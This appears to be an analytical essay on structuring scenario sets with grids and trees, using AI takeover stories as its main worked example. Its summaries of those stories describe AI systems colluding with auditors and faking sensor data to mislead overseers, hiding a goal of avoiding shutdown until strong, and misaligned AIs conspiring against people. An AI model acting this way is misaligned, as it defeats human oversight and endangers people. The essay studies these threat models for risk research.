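Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible rows, so *k* questions give 2^*k* rows. Telling *n* scenarios apart requires at least *n* rows, and therefore at least log₂(*n*) questions, rounded up. Five views of takeoff need at least three questions, as do the seven takeover scenarios discussed later. The 73 entries in *60+ Possible Futures* need at least seven, because six questions give only 64 rows. If some questions have more than two answers, the product of the numbers of answers must be at least *n*.

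This is a minimum, and most collections need more. The best questions divide the remaining scenarios roughly in half. If only one scenario has a yes for a question, a no removes only that scenario, so 73 scenarios could take up to 72 such questions. Frické quotes the logician W. Stanley Jevons on how awkward it would be to divide the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex, then the rest into Surrey and not-Surrey, and so on. The four questions in the takeoff table could produce 16 different rows, but they produce four if one ignores the question marks.

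The rows also reduce the number of comparisons. A collection of 73 scenarios has 2,628 pairs, but after the first few questions the builder needs to compare only scenarios whose rows still match.

### Six risks on seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, codes six risks in this way. Each of the seven dimensions amounts to a question:

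- Intent: does someone mean to do harm?
- Competency: does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted?
- Entity: does the risk come from humans, AI or both together?
- Polarity: does one agent cause the harm, or do several interact?
- Linearity: is the causal path direct, or does it involve feedback loops and cascades?
- Reach: does the harm stay mostly with those involved, or spill over to others?
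- Order: is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one?

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internalised | First |
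| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multiple | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

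The answers under "reach" are the hardest to accept. Chin defines an internalised risk as one whose consequences fall mainly on people directly involved in the activity, but the people who catch an engineered virus usually had no part in making it. Chin's example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction, which would also kill people who were not involved. Changing these answers from "internalised" to "externalised" would make the column much less useful for separating the risks.

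"Variable" also causes problems. Chin uses it in nine of the 42 places, where a dimension is not specifically relevant to a risk. But a cyberattack run by humans has the same row as a CBRN attack, so these seven questions do not always distinguish the two. An intentional cyberattack run entirely by an AI also fits the row for sudden loss of control. Splitting cyber offence into attacks by humans and attacks by AI would at least make the overlap clear and show that another question is missing, perhaps whether the attack is digital or physical.

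Chin also codes gradual loss of control inconsistently, as "variable" for both competency and order in the detailed discussion but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary. "First-order" is doubtful, because in Chin's example AI takes people's jobs and they then lose their autonomy. This closely resembles Chin's illustration of a second-order effect, in which automation causes mass unemployment, which causes political instability.

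Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Besides distinguishing risks, the dimensions help in choosing precautions, because each answer comes with suggested ones. Intentional misuse, for example, calls for checks on who the customers are. A dimension that separates few risks can therefore still be worth keeping, but a wrong answer could lead to the wrong precaution.

### Assumptions that every scenario shares

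Comparing pairs of scenarios can't reveal an assumption that all of them share. Wei Dai, for example, chose only futures for his list in which some part of human values survives, so comparing them wouldn't show that those values might be lost. He stated this restriction openly, but most shared assumptions are harder to see.

One way to find them is to ask what a critic of the whole collection would deny. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of WIRED, listed five assumptions that he saw behind stories of superhuman AI taking over:

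- AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate.
- We will give it general-purpose intelligence like our own.
- We can make human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly rejected all five assumptions. Some of his arguments have held up poorly, such as his expectation that a general-purpose AI would do many things passably and nothing very well, but even a wrong objection can help identify an assumption. He replied to the fifth that thinking is only one part of science, since cells grow at their own pace and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This disagreement can be worded as the question "Can a superintelligent AI make discoveries about as fast as it thinks, or must it wait for experiments?"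 A story in which an AI invents a new weapon over a weekend assumes that it doesn't have to wait.

The builder should check whether the scenarios need what the critic denies. Most takeover stories need intelligence to go well above human level, but not to be unlimited. Kelly challenged that weaker assumption too, asking how we know that we aren't already at the maximum. Only some criticisms can be turned into questions. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the argument that markets would show signs if superintelligence were near, which suggests a question about timing. It also includes the charge that people imagine AI doom because they need something like a god or a demon. The builder can't use that charge, because it is about the people who imagine the scenarios, and no scenario has to assume that it is false.

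After finding a shared assumption, the builder still has to list the alternatives to it. Hoffman's *Make more disjunctions explicit* illustrates this with Euclid's geometry. In a standard version of Euclid's fifth postulate, exactly one line through a point not on a given line never meets the given line. If Euclid had written that there could be none, one or infinitely many such lines, and that he would assume one, readers could easily have seen that there were two other geometries to explore, instead of spending centuries trying to prove the postulate.

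Authors occasionally list their assumptions themselves. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman lists eight behind his account of how one AI might come to control everything. One is that AIs with the same goal will coordinate so well that they count as a single agent. *Paths to failure* makes much the same assumption when it counts AIs with one goal as one AI. But if copies of a system could disagree about how to reach their common goal, the ten thousand copies might behave like many AIs. The matrix would then need a column for the question "Do AIs with the same goal act as one?"

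## How many questions to use, and when a tree serves better than a grid

Each extra question can distinguish more scenarios, but it multiplies the number of cells to examine. Two questions with two answers each make 4 cells, three make 8, and five questions with four answers each make 1,024.

The table below assumes the builder spends ten minutes on each cell, about enough to picture the combination and note whether it makes sense.

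| Axes | Answers on each | Cells | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 9 | 2 | 512 | 85 hours |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 | 171 hours |
| 6 | 5 | 15,625 | 2,604 hours |

A group can write a full story for each cell of a four-cell matrix. One person can read all 32 cells of a five-question matrix in a day. Reading the 1,024 cells of a ten-question matrix would take a month of full-time work, so the builder has to sample them or use a computer.

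Any two axes with four answers each have 16 pairs of answers between them, and a sample of 16 well-chosen cells out of the 1,024 is enough to include every such pair for every two axes. A computer can also list all the cells and remove those that contain a contradictory pair, though someone still has to read the rest. This filtering makes even larger matrices possible, including one with 15 million combinations that experts have rated.

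An empty cell is less informative in a large matrix. Even if each of the 73 entries in *60+ Possible Futures* had its own cell, 951 of the 1,024 cells would be empty, so finding one would be no discovery. In a matrix of eight or 32 cells, an empty one is unusual enough to deserve an explanation. A builder looking for neglected scenarios should therefore probably start with three to five yes-or-no questions. If that is too crude, adding an answer to one question creates fewer new cells than adding another question. A fifth answer on one axis would expand the 1,024-cell matrix to 1,280 cells, while another yes-or-no question would expand it to 2,048.

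### The dispute over two axes

Most corporate planners stop at two axes, partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They usually present between two and six scenarios, most often four. A company's directors can learn four stories in a morning, give each a name and argue about which one would hurt them most. Planners also have time to write four stories properly, with dates, people and causes, but if they had to write 32, most would get only a paragraph.

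A two-by-two grid leaves out the questions that did not become axes. Suppose a group has nine yes-or-no factors and picks two. Each quadrant then covers 128 combinations of the other seven, and the group writes a story for one of them. It could have picked any of 36 pairs of axes, each with its own four stories. Planners normally choose the factors that seem most important and most uncertain, but the decision they face may not depend on those two. Ramirez and Wilkinson, who examined how practitioners use the method, found its simplicity very attractive but called it "apparent".

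Scenario planners rarely use a third factor. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes a textbook by Wright and Cairns in which factor C is only a reserve. If some combination of factors A and B looks implausible, planners may merge the two into one factor and use C as the other axis, which still gives four quadrants.

### Sixteen scenarios instead of four

Roth and colleagues blame the problem on how planners word their axes. They call a distinction "true" if its two sides exclude each other and together cover everything. "Positive or negative" roughly qualifies, but "present or future" does not, because it leaves out the past. Scenario planners mostly use sliding scales between two extremes, which can often both be true or both be false.

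Their test case is "Four Scenarios for the Digital Transformation", a two-by-two matrix that Bodrožić and Adler published in 2022. One axis runs from proactive public policy, in which the state helps to build new economic systems, to laissez-faire policy. The other runs from business process management, in which managers design and control each workflow, to management through community and collaboration. The policy axis leaves out a socialist command economy, which fits neither extreme. The two ends of the management axis can overlap, since a company can both control its workflows and collaborate.

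Roth and colleagues therefore turn each of the four extremes into its own yes-or-no question. Is policy proactive? Is it laissez-faire? Do companies manage by process? Do they manage by collaboration? Four questions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenarios. The paper lists them as rows of zeros and ones, but they are easier to read as a four-by-four table with the paper's numbering.

| | Neither style of management | Process only | Collaboration only | Both styles |
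|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither policy** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Proactive only** | 5 | 7: Digital authoritarianism | 6: Digital democracy | 8 |
| **Laissez-faire only** | 9 | 11: Digital oligarchy | 10: Digital localism | 12 |
| **Both policies** | 13 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

The original matrix fills only the four cells in the middle. The other twelve, or 75 percent, are missing from it without comment.

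Some of the twelve look like real omissions. The right-hand column contains worlds where companies use both styles of management, a mixture researchers already call "collaborative business process management". The bottom row is more doubtful because it requires a state that both leads the economy and leaves it alone, which is a contradiction if laissez-faire means having no proactive policy. For scenario 16, Roth and colleagues resolve this by imagining an entrepreneurial state that competes with private entrepreneurs in an otherwise free market. They also keep scenario 1, in which none of the four factors matters, as a "null scenario" to remind planners that they may have chosen the wrong factors.

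Two-by-two matrices omit scenarios whenever both ends of an axis can be true, or both false. It is harder to say whether the omitted scenarios are critical, because the paper describes only one of the new combinations of active factors, Scenario 16, and does not test whether seeing all sixteen scenarios would change anyone's decisions.

The larger design is still usable with four factors. Its sixteen cells fit on a page and, at ten minutes each, take less than three hours. But Roth and colleagues say their method can take any number of factors, and ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 rows. Yes-or-no factors also cannot express degree, which the original sliding scales could. If each of the four factors could be absent, moderate or dominant, there would be 81 scenarios instead of 16. Roth and colleagues accept that larger sets may need computer support. They recommend their method mainly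 where two axes seem too crude, and think a two-by-two matrix is enough elsewhere if it uses true distinctions.

### Four small grids

Mengesha and colleagues keep their matrix small in another way, by varying the questions with the kind of crisis. They define six yes-or-no questions but use only three for each of four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats.

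| Axis | The two answers | Classes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Few actors have the capability, or many do | Loss of control, biological, cyber |
| Harm type | The harm is tangible or intangible | Loss of control |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI has begun to improve itself repeatedly, or it has not | Loss of control |
| Autonomy | AI takes the decisive action alone, or a person must approve it | Concentration of power, cyber |
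| Intent | Someone aims at the outcome, or nobody does | Concentration of power, biological, cyber |
| Legitimacy | The actor has authority to use the capability for this purpose, or does not | Concentration of power, biological |

The four classes would need 32 scenarios, one for each combination, each being the most severe the team can find. Using all six axes for every class would have made 4 × 64 = 256 combinations. The team also lists 65 things a government might need to be able to do in a crisis, such as cutting off a dangerous AI system from its computing power. Rating all 65 against 256 scenarios would mean 16,640 pairs, compared with 2,080 for 32 scenarios.

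Yet the paper's full matrix has 28 scenarios, and its comparison with the British government's five worlds has 29. Neither the limitations section nor the appendix on the scenario collection explains why there are not 32. One possible reason is that the team took all its scenarios from published sources, so a combination nobody had written about would have stayed empty. In that case, the missing combinations would be good places to look for neglected futures. The gaps may also affect the results, because the team weights every scenario equally, so a kind of crisis with fewer scenarios in the library counts for less.

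Even with these small grids, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities in its pilot. The rating is slow because each pair of scenario and capability requires several judgements. A rater first decides whether the scenario creates any need for the capability. If it does, the rater judges how much the capability would help, whether the response would fail without it, what harm it would do and whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

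In the pilot, scenarios varied as much within a class as between classes. This supports the decision to collect up to eight scenarios per class, because no single "typical" crisis can represent the rest. Some loss-of-control scenarios made as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, while "Winning the AGI Race", from the class on concentration of power, made none indispensable.

The classes still differed usefully in the gap between the capabilities that crises would call for and those that a government could improvise. The team calculated this gap as 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats, where existing institutions can take on some of the work. These figures could change once someone rates the other 52 capabilities. The team also says that different researchers would have chosen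 different classes and axes, and so produced a different set of possibilities.

### When a grid fails

A grid applies every question to every scenario, so nested questions like those of Michael Bess produce meaningless cells. For example, a grid could ask whether anyone builds AI far more capable than people, whether that AI pursues the goals its makers intended, and whether its makers keep it secret. Three yes-or-no questions give eight cells, but the last two apply only if someone builds the AI, so there are only five possible stories, one without such AI and four with it.

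The tree has five endings because it includes each question only on the branches where it arises. A grid of the same three yes-or-no questions has eight cells, so three are meaningless. Adding "does not arise" as a third answer to the last two questions expands the grid to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cells, of which 13 are meaningless. The difference is much greater with longer chains. If there are six yes-or-no questions, and each one after the first arises only after a yes to the one before, the tree has seven endings and the grid has 64 cells.

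Sometimes a question arises but hardly matters. The Centre for Future Generations judged the alignment of very advanced AI a less critical concern in futures where AI does not automate AI research, since AI is less likely to become highly capable and autonomous there. Yet 256 of the Centre's 512 combinations had no automated research, and the alignment question divided them into two sets of 128.

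A grid also doesn't record the order of events. The Centre's nine factors include whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether the main powers sign a binding agreement to restrict dangerous development. In one story, the powers sign first, and AI later automates research under international supervision. In another, a company automates research in secret, and governments sign in a panic afterwards. Both stories get two yeses, although the agreement shapes the technology in the first and comes too late to do so in the second. The builder could add a question about which came first, but it would apply only if both events happened.

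The Centre met this problem when it started writing the scenarios it had selected from a grid. It drafted them year by year and gave scenarios that began in the same way a shared opening, up to the event where they diverged, so the written scenarios formed a tree.

Mengesha and colleagues also had to add timing back to their cells. Their raters divide each scenario into a series of moments and look for the earliest one at which a government would need a capability, know that it should use it, and still be able to use it effectively. For example, preventive monitoring is useful before something goes wrong, while containment is relevant only afterwards.

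### Two trees of AI futures

*Paths to singleton*, Hoffman's 2016 framework, is a tree about who ends up with power. The outcome is either a singleton, which is a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, or a lasting multipolar world. The tree first splits on how far ahead the people and AI systems involved can think.

- No foresight: everyone does whatever pays in the short run.
  - Progress is smooth. A project gets ahead by improving its own AI, trading, seizing resources or attracting the best researchers.
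  - Progress is sudden. A project gains a large stock of insights, prestige, money, hardware or data at once.
- Foresight about the technology: an actor plans ahead but expects others not to.
  - A singleton would arise anyway. The actor holds back rivals, speeds up its own project or tries to win over the leading one.
  - A singleton is not feasible. The actor does nothing special.
  - A singleton is feasible but needs an extraordinary investment. The actor makes it.
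- Foresight about one another: everyone plans ahead and expects others to do the same.
  - Some responses favour a singleton, such as an arms race.
  - Others favour a multipolar world, such as sharing discoveries or joining forces against the leader.

In the middle part, a grid of the three situations and four possible responses (hold back rivals, speed up, win over the leader or do nothing special) would have 12 cells. The tree needs only five branches because the sensible response depends on the situation. For example, an actor who thinks a singleton is not feasible has no reason to race to build one.

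Hoffman wrote in *What is a conceptual hierarchy?* that he wanted a hierarchy to see which beliefs "screen off other disagreements". Two people who disagree about whether a singleton is feasible can settle that first, instead of arguing about how a government should try to control one.

Time matters in this tree as well, because Hoffman assumes that a singleton is permanent, whereas a multipolar world can still turn into one. He concluded that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, because it would pre-empt the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in the comments that people might not take the fastest path, or might block it, and then the slower ones would matter. This seems right, and it is a reason not to prune a branch merely because another is faster.

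The *Singularity Possibilities Map* turns a tree into an online questionnaire. It has about 50 questions on AI capability, alignment, governance and power, but a visitor answers only about 20 because not every question comes up on every route. The answers lead to one of 28 endings, with a timeline of how it came about. The endings belong to 13 families, such as "The Plateau", "The Flourishing", "The Escape" and "The Ruin".

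Twenty yes-or-no questions could produce more than a million routes to just 28 endings, so many routes must lead to the same ending. The map is therefore a tree whose branches rejoin. Five well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to tell the 28 endings apart. The others may still be worth asking, because they make the story more specific and let a visitor see which beliefs don't affect the outcome.

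Trees also make it easy to work with probabilities. In the *Map of AI futures*, an interactive flowchart, users estimate how likely each answer is if events have already reached that question. The flowchart multiplies the probabilities along each path. If someone gives the first step a 50 percent chance, and the second a 20 percent chance if the first happens, the path has a 10 percent chance.

The flowchart's result depends heavily on which branches its author drew, because moving the sliders can't add a missing path. One reader who tried it got an 8.9 percent chance of extinction and a 1.1 percent chance of a good outcome, with the rest in between. Their own estimates were about 10 percent for extinction and 88 percent for utopia. The reader suspected that a few key paths were missing, or that the questions didn't fit their view of the world.

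### What a tree hides

A missing path is hard to notice in a tree because the tree shows only the branches its author drew. A grid has a cell for every combination, including those that nobody has thought about.

Hoffman's two branches on smooth and sudden progress each list ways for a project to get ahead, but the lists overlap, and most of the items fit into one table.

| Source of the lead | Smooth progress | Sudden progress |
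|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | An AI improves itself step by step | One insight makes further research much easier |
| Prestige | The best researchers gradually gather at the leading project | A dramatic lead attracts them |
| Money | An AI earns money by trading and spends it on growth | An AI commits a huge fraud, or quickly outcompetes most human workers |
| Hardware | An AI seizes some computers, improves and then seizes better-defended ones | An AI takes over a large share of the world's networked computers |
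| Training data | (empty) | A project gets hold of an especially useful private dataset |

The empty cell is easy to fill. A company might slowly pull ahead because its customers provide more useful data every year, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Hoffman lists data among the resources that every project has, but the tree has no branch for this scenario. The omission is hard to spot in the tree because the two lists are several pages apart.

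The endings of the *Singularity Possibilities Map* seem to form an implicit grid too, with families of endings on one axis and speed on the other. Judging by their titles, "The Gilded Singularity" has a fast version, "The Fast Lane", and a slow one, "The Long Divide", while "The New Hierarchy" has "The Instant Caste" and "The Slow Enclosure". "The Capture" has only one ending. A reader who saw the endings in a table would probably ask whether a slow capture would differ from a sudden one.

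Reading down a column can also reveal a gap. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the forerunner of the British government's five current worlds, scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on five axes. The scores for global cooperation are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The office had deliberately left out largely benign scenarios, so the lack of high scores is unsurprising, but the column makes it easy to see. The 2026 set includes a world that scores 5. If a tree had included the cooperation question only on certain branches, readers would not have seen all five scores side by side.

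Unclear answers also do more damage in a tree. Cotton-Barratt asked Hoffman where to put a world in which many actors with different goals cooperate so closely that they act as one. Hoffman admitted that the line between such a world and a singleton was blurry, and called this a major weakness of dividing the possibilities so cleanly. In a grid, a doubtful case would go in one of two neighbouring cells, and the questions would be the same either way. If a tree began by asking "singleton or multipolar?", a close call would decide which of two distant branches the case went on, and therefore which questions came next.

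Builders can combine the two forms by using a tree for the one or two questions that determine which others arise, then ending each branch in a small grid. Mengesha and colleagues in effect do this, since their first question is the class of crisis, and each of its four answers leads to its own eight cells. Their design also shows a drawback of the combination. They ask about intent in three of the classes but not in loss of control, so an AI that someone sets loose on purpose has no cell of its own.

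## A worked matrix: seven AI takeover scenarios on three questions

In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven well-known stories in which AI systems take control away from people. They had been confused about how the stories were related, so they looked for the assumptions on which the stories differed and settled on three questions. Each question has two answers, so the matrix has eight cells.

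Clarke and Martin used "takeover" to mean a future in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Some later stories meet only one of these two conditions.

### The seven stories

Two of the seven begin with a sudden jump in what AI can do.

"Brain-in-a-box" is the story most people remember from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A single AI quickly becomes far better than people at everything, in a world otherwise much like today's, and nobody can stop it once it has improved itself. In one version, it pursues a bad goal its makers trained it toward, such as maximising production. In the other, it pursues a different goal it picked up during training.

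In "Flash economy", by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several AIs become superintelligent within months, which is just slow enough for their abilities to spread from one to another. They divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting, and each runs a large part of some industry and aims to maximise production and exchange. People enjoy free housing and food at first, but the machines eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

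The other five stories have no sudden jump.

In Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like, part 1", many AIs gradually take on work such as policing and running companies. They pursue easily measured targets, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. Their goals slowly gain influence over the future at the expense of people's goals, with no single moment when people lose control.

"Another (outer) alignment failure story", also by Christiano, starts the same way, but the AIs try to make the world look good to human judges. When a factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, engineers add sensors and penalties, and this works for a while. Eventually the AIs find it easier to control what the sensors show than to improve the world, and they kill or disempower anyone who might interfere.

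Critch's "Production Web" is a slower version of the Flash economy. Companies train their systems to maximise output without asking for human approval, and the systems use up resources that people need but machines don't.

In "What failure looks like, part 2", AIs again spread gradually, but training has left them with goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. They obey while they are weak. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and people never regain control.

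"Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage", by Daniel Kokotajlo, also starts with many AIs throughout the economy. One of them buys more hardware and invests more in improving itself, until its lead is large enough to defeat all opposition. Its goal could be misaligned in either way.

### The eight cells

Clarke and Martin's questions, slightly reworded, are:

- Speed: does AI capability jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would lead one to expect?
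- Number: does one AI system take over, or do many?
- Misalignment: is it outer or inner?

| | Outer misalignment | Inner misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump, one system** | Brain-in-a-box, first version | Brain-in-a-box, second version |
| **Sudden jump, many systems** | Flash economy | (empty) |
| **No sudden jump, one system** | Soft takeoff | Soft takeoff |
| **No sudden jump, many systems** | What failure looks like, part 1; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

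The stories fill seven of the eight cells. The empty cell combines a sudden jump, many systems and inner misalignment. In such a story, several AIs would surpass human ability within months, each with a goal that nobody had trained it toward. We can't tell from the table whether this combination is impossible or just hasn't been written about.

The matrix looks fuller than it is because soft takeoff appears twice. Clarke and Martin said that the AI in this scenario could be outer or inner misaligned. A stricter version of the matrix would list its misalignment as "not specified", leaving only five cells with a scenario that definitely belongs there.

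Speed and number of agents need separate questions because flash economy and soft takeoff combine them differently from the two loss-of-control risks in Chin. Chin codes sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent and gradual loss of control as the work of several, so someone building a matrix from only those two risks would see no reason to ask both questions.

### Three stories in one cell

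The three stories in the lower left cell differ mainly in how badly people chose the training goal. Clarke and Martin compared such a goal to a window through which the AI sees the world. The window consists of human feedback and measures such as GDP, unemployment and approval ratings, and training favours AIs that make the view look good. An AI can hardly do great harm without spoiling the view if the window is large and clear, but if the window shows only factory output, everyone could die without affecting the score.

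| | What failure looks like, part 1 | Another (outer) alignment failure story | Production Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The window** | Large and detailed | Smaller and easier to fool | Output only |
| **What happens to people** | Perhaps an even chance that the AIs leave some alone | Death or total loss of power | Extinction |
| **When it is too late** | Latest, with no clear moment | Sooner | Sooner still |
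| **Accidents that serve as warnings** | Fewest or mildest | More likely or more severe | Most likely or most severe |
| **Competition needed to explain why people carry on** | Strong | Probably stronger | Strongest |

These differences affect what governments should do. A government that plans to act after the first serious accident could do quite well in Production Web, where such accidents are likely, but badly in part 1 of What failure looks like, where there may be none.

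By contrast, Clarke and Martin doubted that the two versions of brain-in-a-box would play out differently. In both, a superintelligent AI seeks influence and can seize it. The only difference they suggested was that, early on, people might find it easier to bargain with or blackmail an AI whose goal they could understand, such as maximising production. The misalignment question therefore puts these two scenarios in different groups though they are nearly the same, and it also groups together three scenarios that differ more from each other.

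Part of the trouble is that Clarke and Martin originally asked both what goals the AIs pursue and whether these are outer or inner misaligned, and the eight-cell table keeps only the second question. An AI can also be both outer and inner misaligned, since its makers could train it toward a bad goal and it could still acquire a different one. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, it hardly matters whether the training goal was good, because the AIs don't adopt it.

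*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) offers a definition that avoids the problem. For people who want to prevent a takeover, it counts an AI as misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world, wherever its goal came from. Using this definition would merge the two columns and halve the table. But engineers training an AI still need the distinction, because choosing a better training goal won't help if the AI learns a different one.

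Another solution is to ask how far the AI's goal is from what people want. Clarke and Martin ordered the four gradual stories with many systems by this distance, with part 2 of *What failure looks like* as the worst. Allowing four answers to this question instead of two gives the matrix 16 cells.

| | Detailed measures of what people want | Whatever looks good to people | A crude target such as output | A goal unrelated to training |
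|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump, one system** | (empty) | (empty) | Brain-in-a-box, first version | Brain-in-a-box, second version |
| **Sudden jump, many systems** | (empty) | (empty) | Flash economy | (empty) |
| **No sudden jump, one system** | Soft takeoff? | Soft takeoff? | Soft takeoff? | Soft takeoff? |
| **No sudden jump, many systems** | What failure looks like, part 1 | Another (outer) alignment failure story | Production Web | What failure looks like, part 2 |

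Five cells are now empty. One was empty before, and the other four combine a sudden jump with a training goal that is at least superficially close to what people want. None of the seven stories covers a laboratory that chooses its AI's goal with some care, gets it slightly wrong, and then sees the AI's abilities suddenly jump. This gap wasn't visible in the eight-cell table because a crude goal and a nearly right one both count as outer misalignment. The gap depends on taking "maximise production" literally as the goal in brain-in-a-box, although Clarke and Martin offered it only as an example.

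### What all seven take for granted

Clarke and Martin listed six more questions that aren't in the table, and for two of them the answer is the same for all seven stories. In every story, the AIs have general abilities and are agentic, meaning that they can carry out long-term plans to reach large-scale goals in the physical world. Listing both questions made these shared assumptions visible. Clarke and Martin thought a takeover by AI that can't plan was implausible, but they asked for more stories about agentic AIs with narrow abilities, which almost nobody seemed to have discussed. An example might be a system that is brilliant at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else.

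The other four questions concern competitive pressure, when and how the takeover becomes irreversible, how similar the AIs are, and whether they cooperate or fight. The seven stories differ on some of these, but Clarke and Martin didn't need these questions to tell the stories apart.

All seven scenarios also assume that AI takes over, because the comparison covers only takeovers. In Christiano's second story, engineers fix each problem as it appears, until the fixes stop working. In the discussion below the comparison, one of its two authors acknowledged that the fixes might keep working, in which case many AIs and people could coexist well permanently. The table omits that future, although it begins the same way.

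A reader objected there that the border between the takeover stories and peaceful ones is blurry, giving the example of Eric Drexler's world of AI services, which is not far from Flash economy. The reply was that the outcomes probably still fall into two groups, since people either keep their influence over the future or lose more and more of it. That may be right about how things end, but a reader partway through one of these stories might not know which group it belonged to, since people in Flash economy spend the first year thinking everything is wonderful.

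### How much do the seven cover?

Clarke and Martin supported their choice of stories with a survey that Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had run in August 2020. The three sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

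| Scenario in the survey | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence (brain-in-a-box) | 16% |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | 18% |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | 16% |
| **These three together** | **about 49%** |
| War and misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

The 49 percent covers only three of the seven stories. The survey didn't ask about soft takeoff, and the remaining three came out after the respondents had answered. Some respondents also used "other" for variations on the three stories already covered. One of the two authors therefore estimated that the comparison covered between 50 and 75 percent, probably closer to 50.

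The scenarios of war and misuse, at 26 percent, fall outside a collection about AI takeover because people cause the catastrophe in them, so their absence from the matrix isn't a gap. A collection about every way AI could ruin the future would have to include them, and its matrix would probably need a question about whether anyone intends the harm.

The average of 25 percent for "other" is harder to interpret, because it could cover one missing scenario or fifty. It also doesn't show whether the empty cell is likely, since nobody asked about that cell. The comments some respondents left are more useful for finding neglected scenarios, because most of the "other" scenarios they described had no public write-up.

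Even the 49 percent averages the answers of people who disagreed strongly. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. The figures also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because the respondents had to assume one.

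So the survey is decent evidence that its three stories were not fringe concerns in 2020, but weak evidence about whether a list of seven is nearly complete.

### Placing later stories

Three later works show how well the questions apply to newer scenarios. *AI 2040* (2026) has two rows in the table because it describes both a plan and what happens without it.

| Story | Sudden jump? | One system or many? | Outer or inner? |
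|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Probably yes | One, then two, then one | Unclear, then neither |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Many | Neither is necessary |
| *AI 2040*, without the plan | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| *AI 2040*, with the plan | No, because governments prevent it | Does not arise | Does not arise |

#### AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In both, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research. In the race ending, OpenBrain has by March 2027 an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and by December one that outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task.

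Progress over the nine months is much faster than in the past, so it counts as a sudden jump by Clarke and Martin's wording, although no single step is a leap. OpenBrain's AI speeds up the company's progress on algorithms threefold in January, fourfold in March, tenfold in June and about fiftyfold in September. The writers thought the developments of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A yes-or-no question could get a different answer at each end of that range.

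Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three speeds, which Sarma and colleagues discuss in their review of forecasts. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. On this scale, *AI 2027* is moderate at both ends of its writers' range. Flash economy is also moderate, while brain-in-a-box could be fast or moderate. With three speeds, the matrix would have 12 cells.

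The number question raises a different problem, because its answer changes over time. In late 2027, OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of its AI Agent-5, which share a memory and pursue the same goal, so they count as one system. By then people have probably lost their last chance of staying in control. In 2028 a Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing. Its goals are also bad but somewhat different, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them and inherits the values of both. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

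If the matrix records only how the story ends, the story belongs with brain-in-a-box. But between 2028 and 2029, after a very fast takeoff, there are two misaligned superintelligent AIs, which puts the story close to the empty cell. A builder can keep this information by asking how many AIs with different goals there are when people lose control, and how many there are at the end. A third question, which Clarke and Martin had already listed, could be whether the AIs fight, divide the world or merge.

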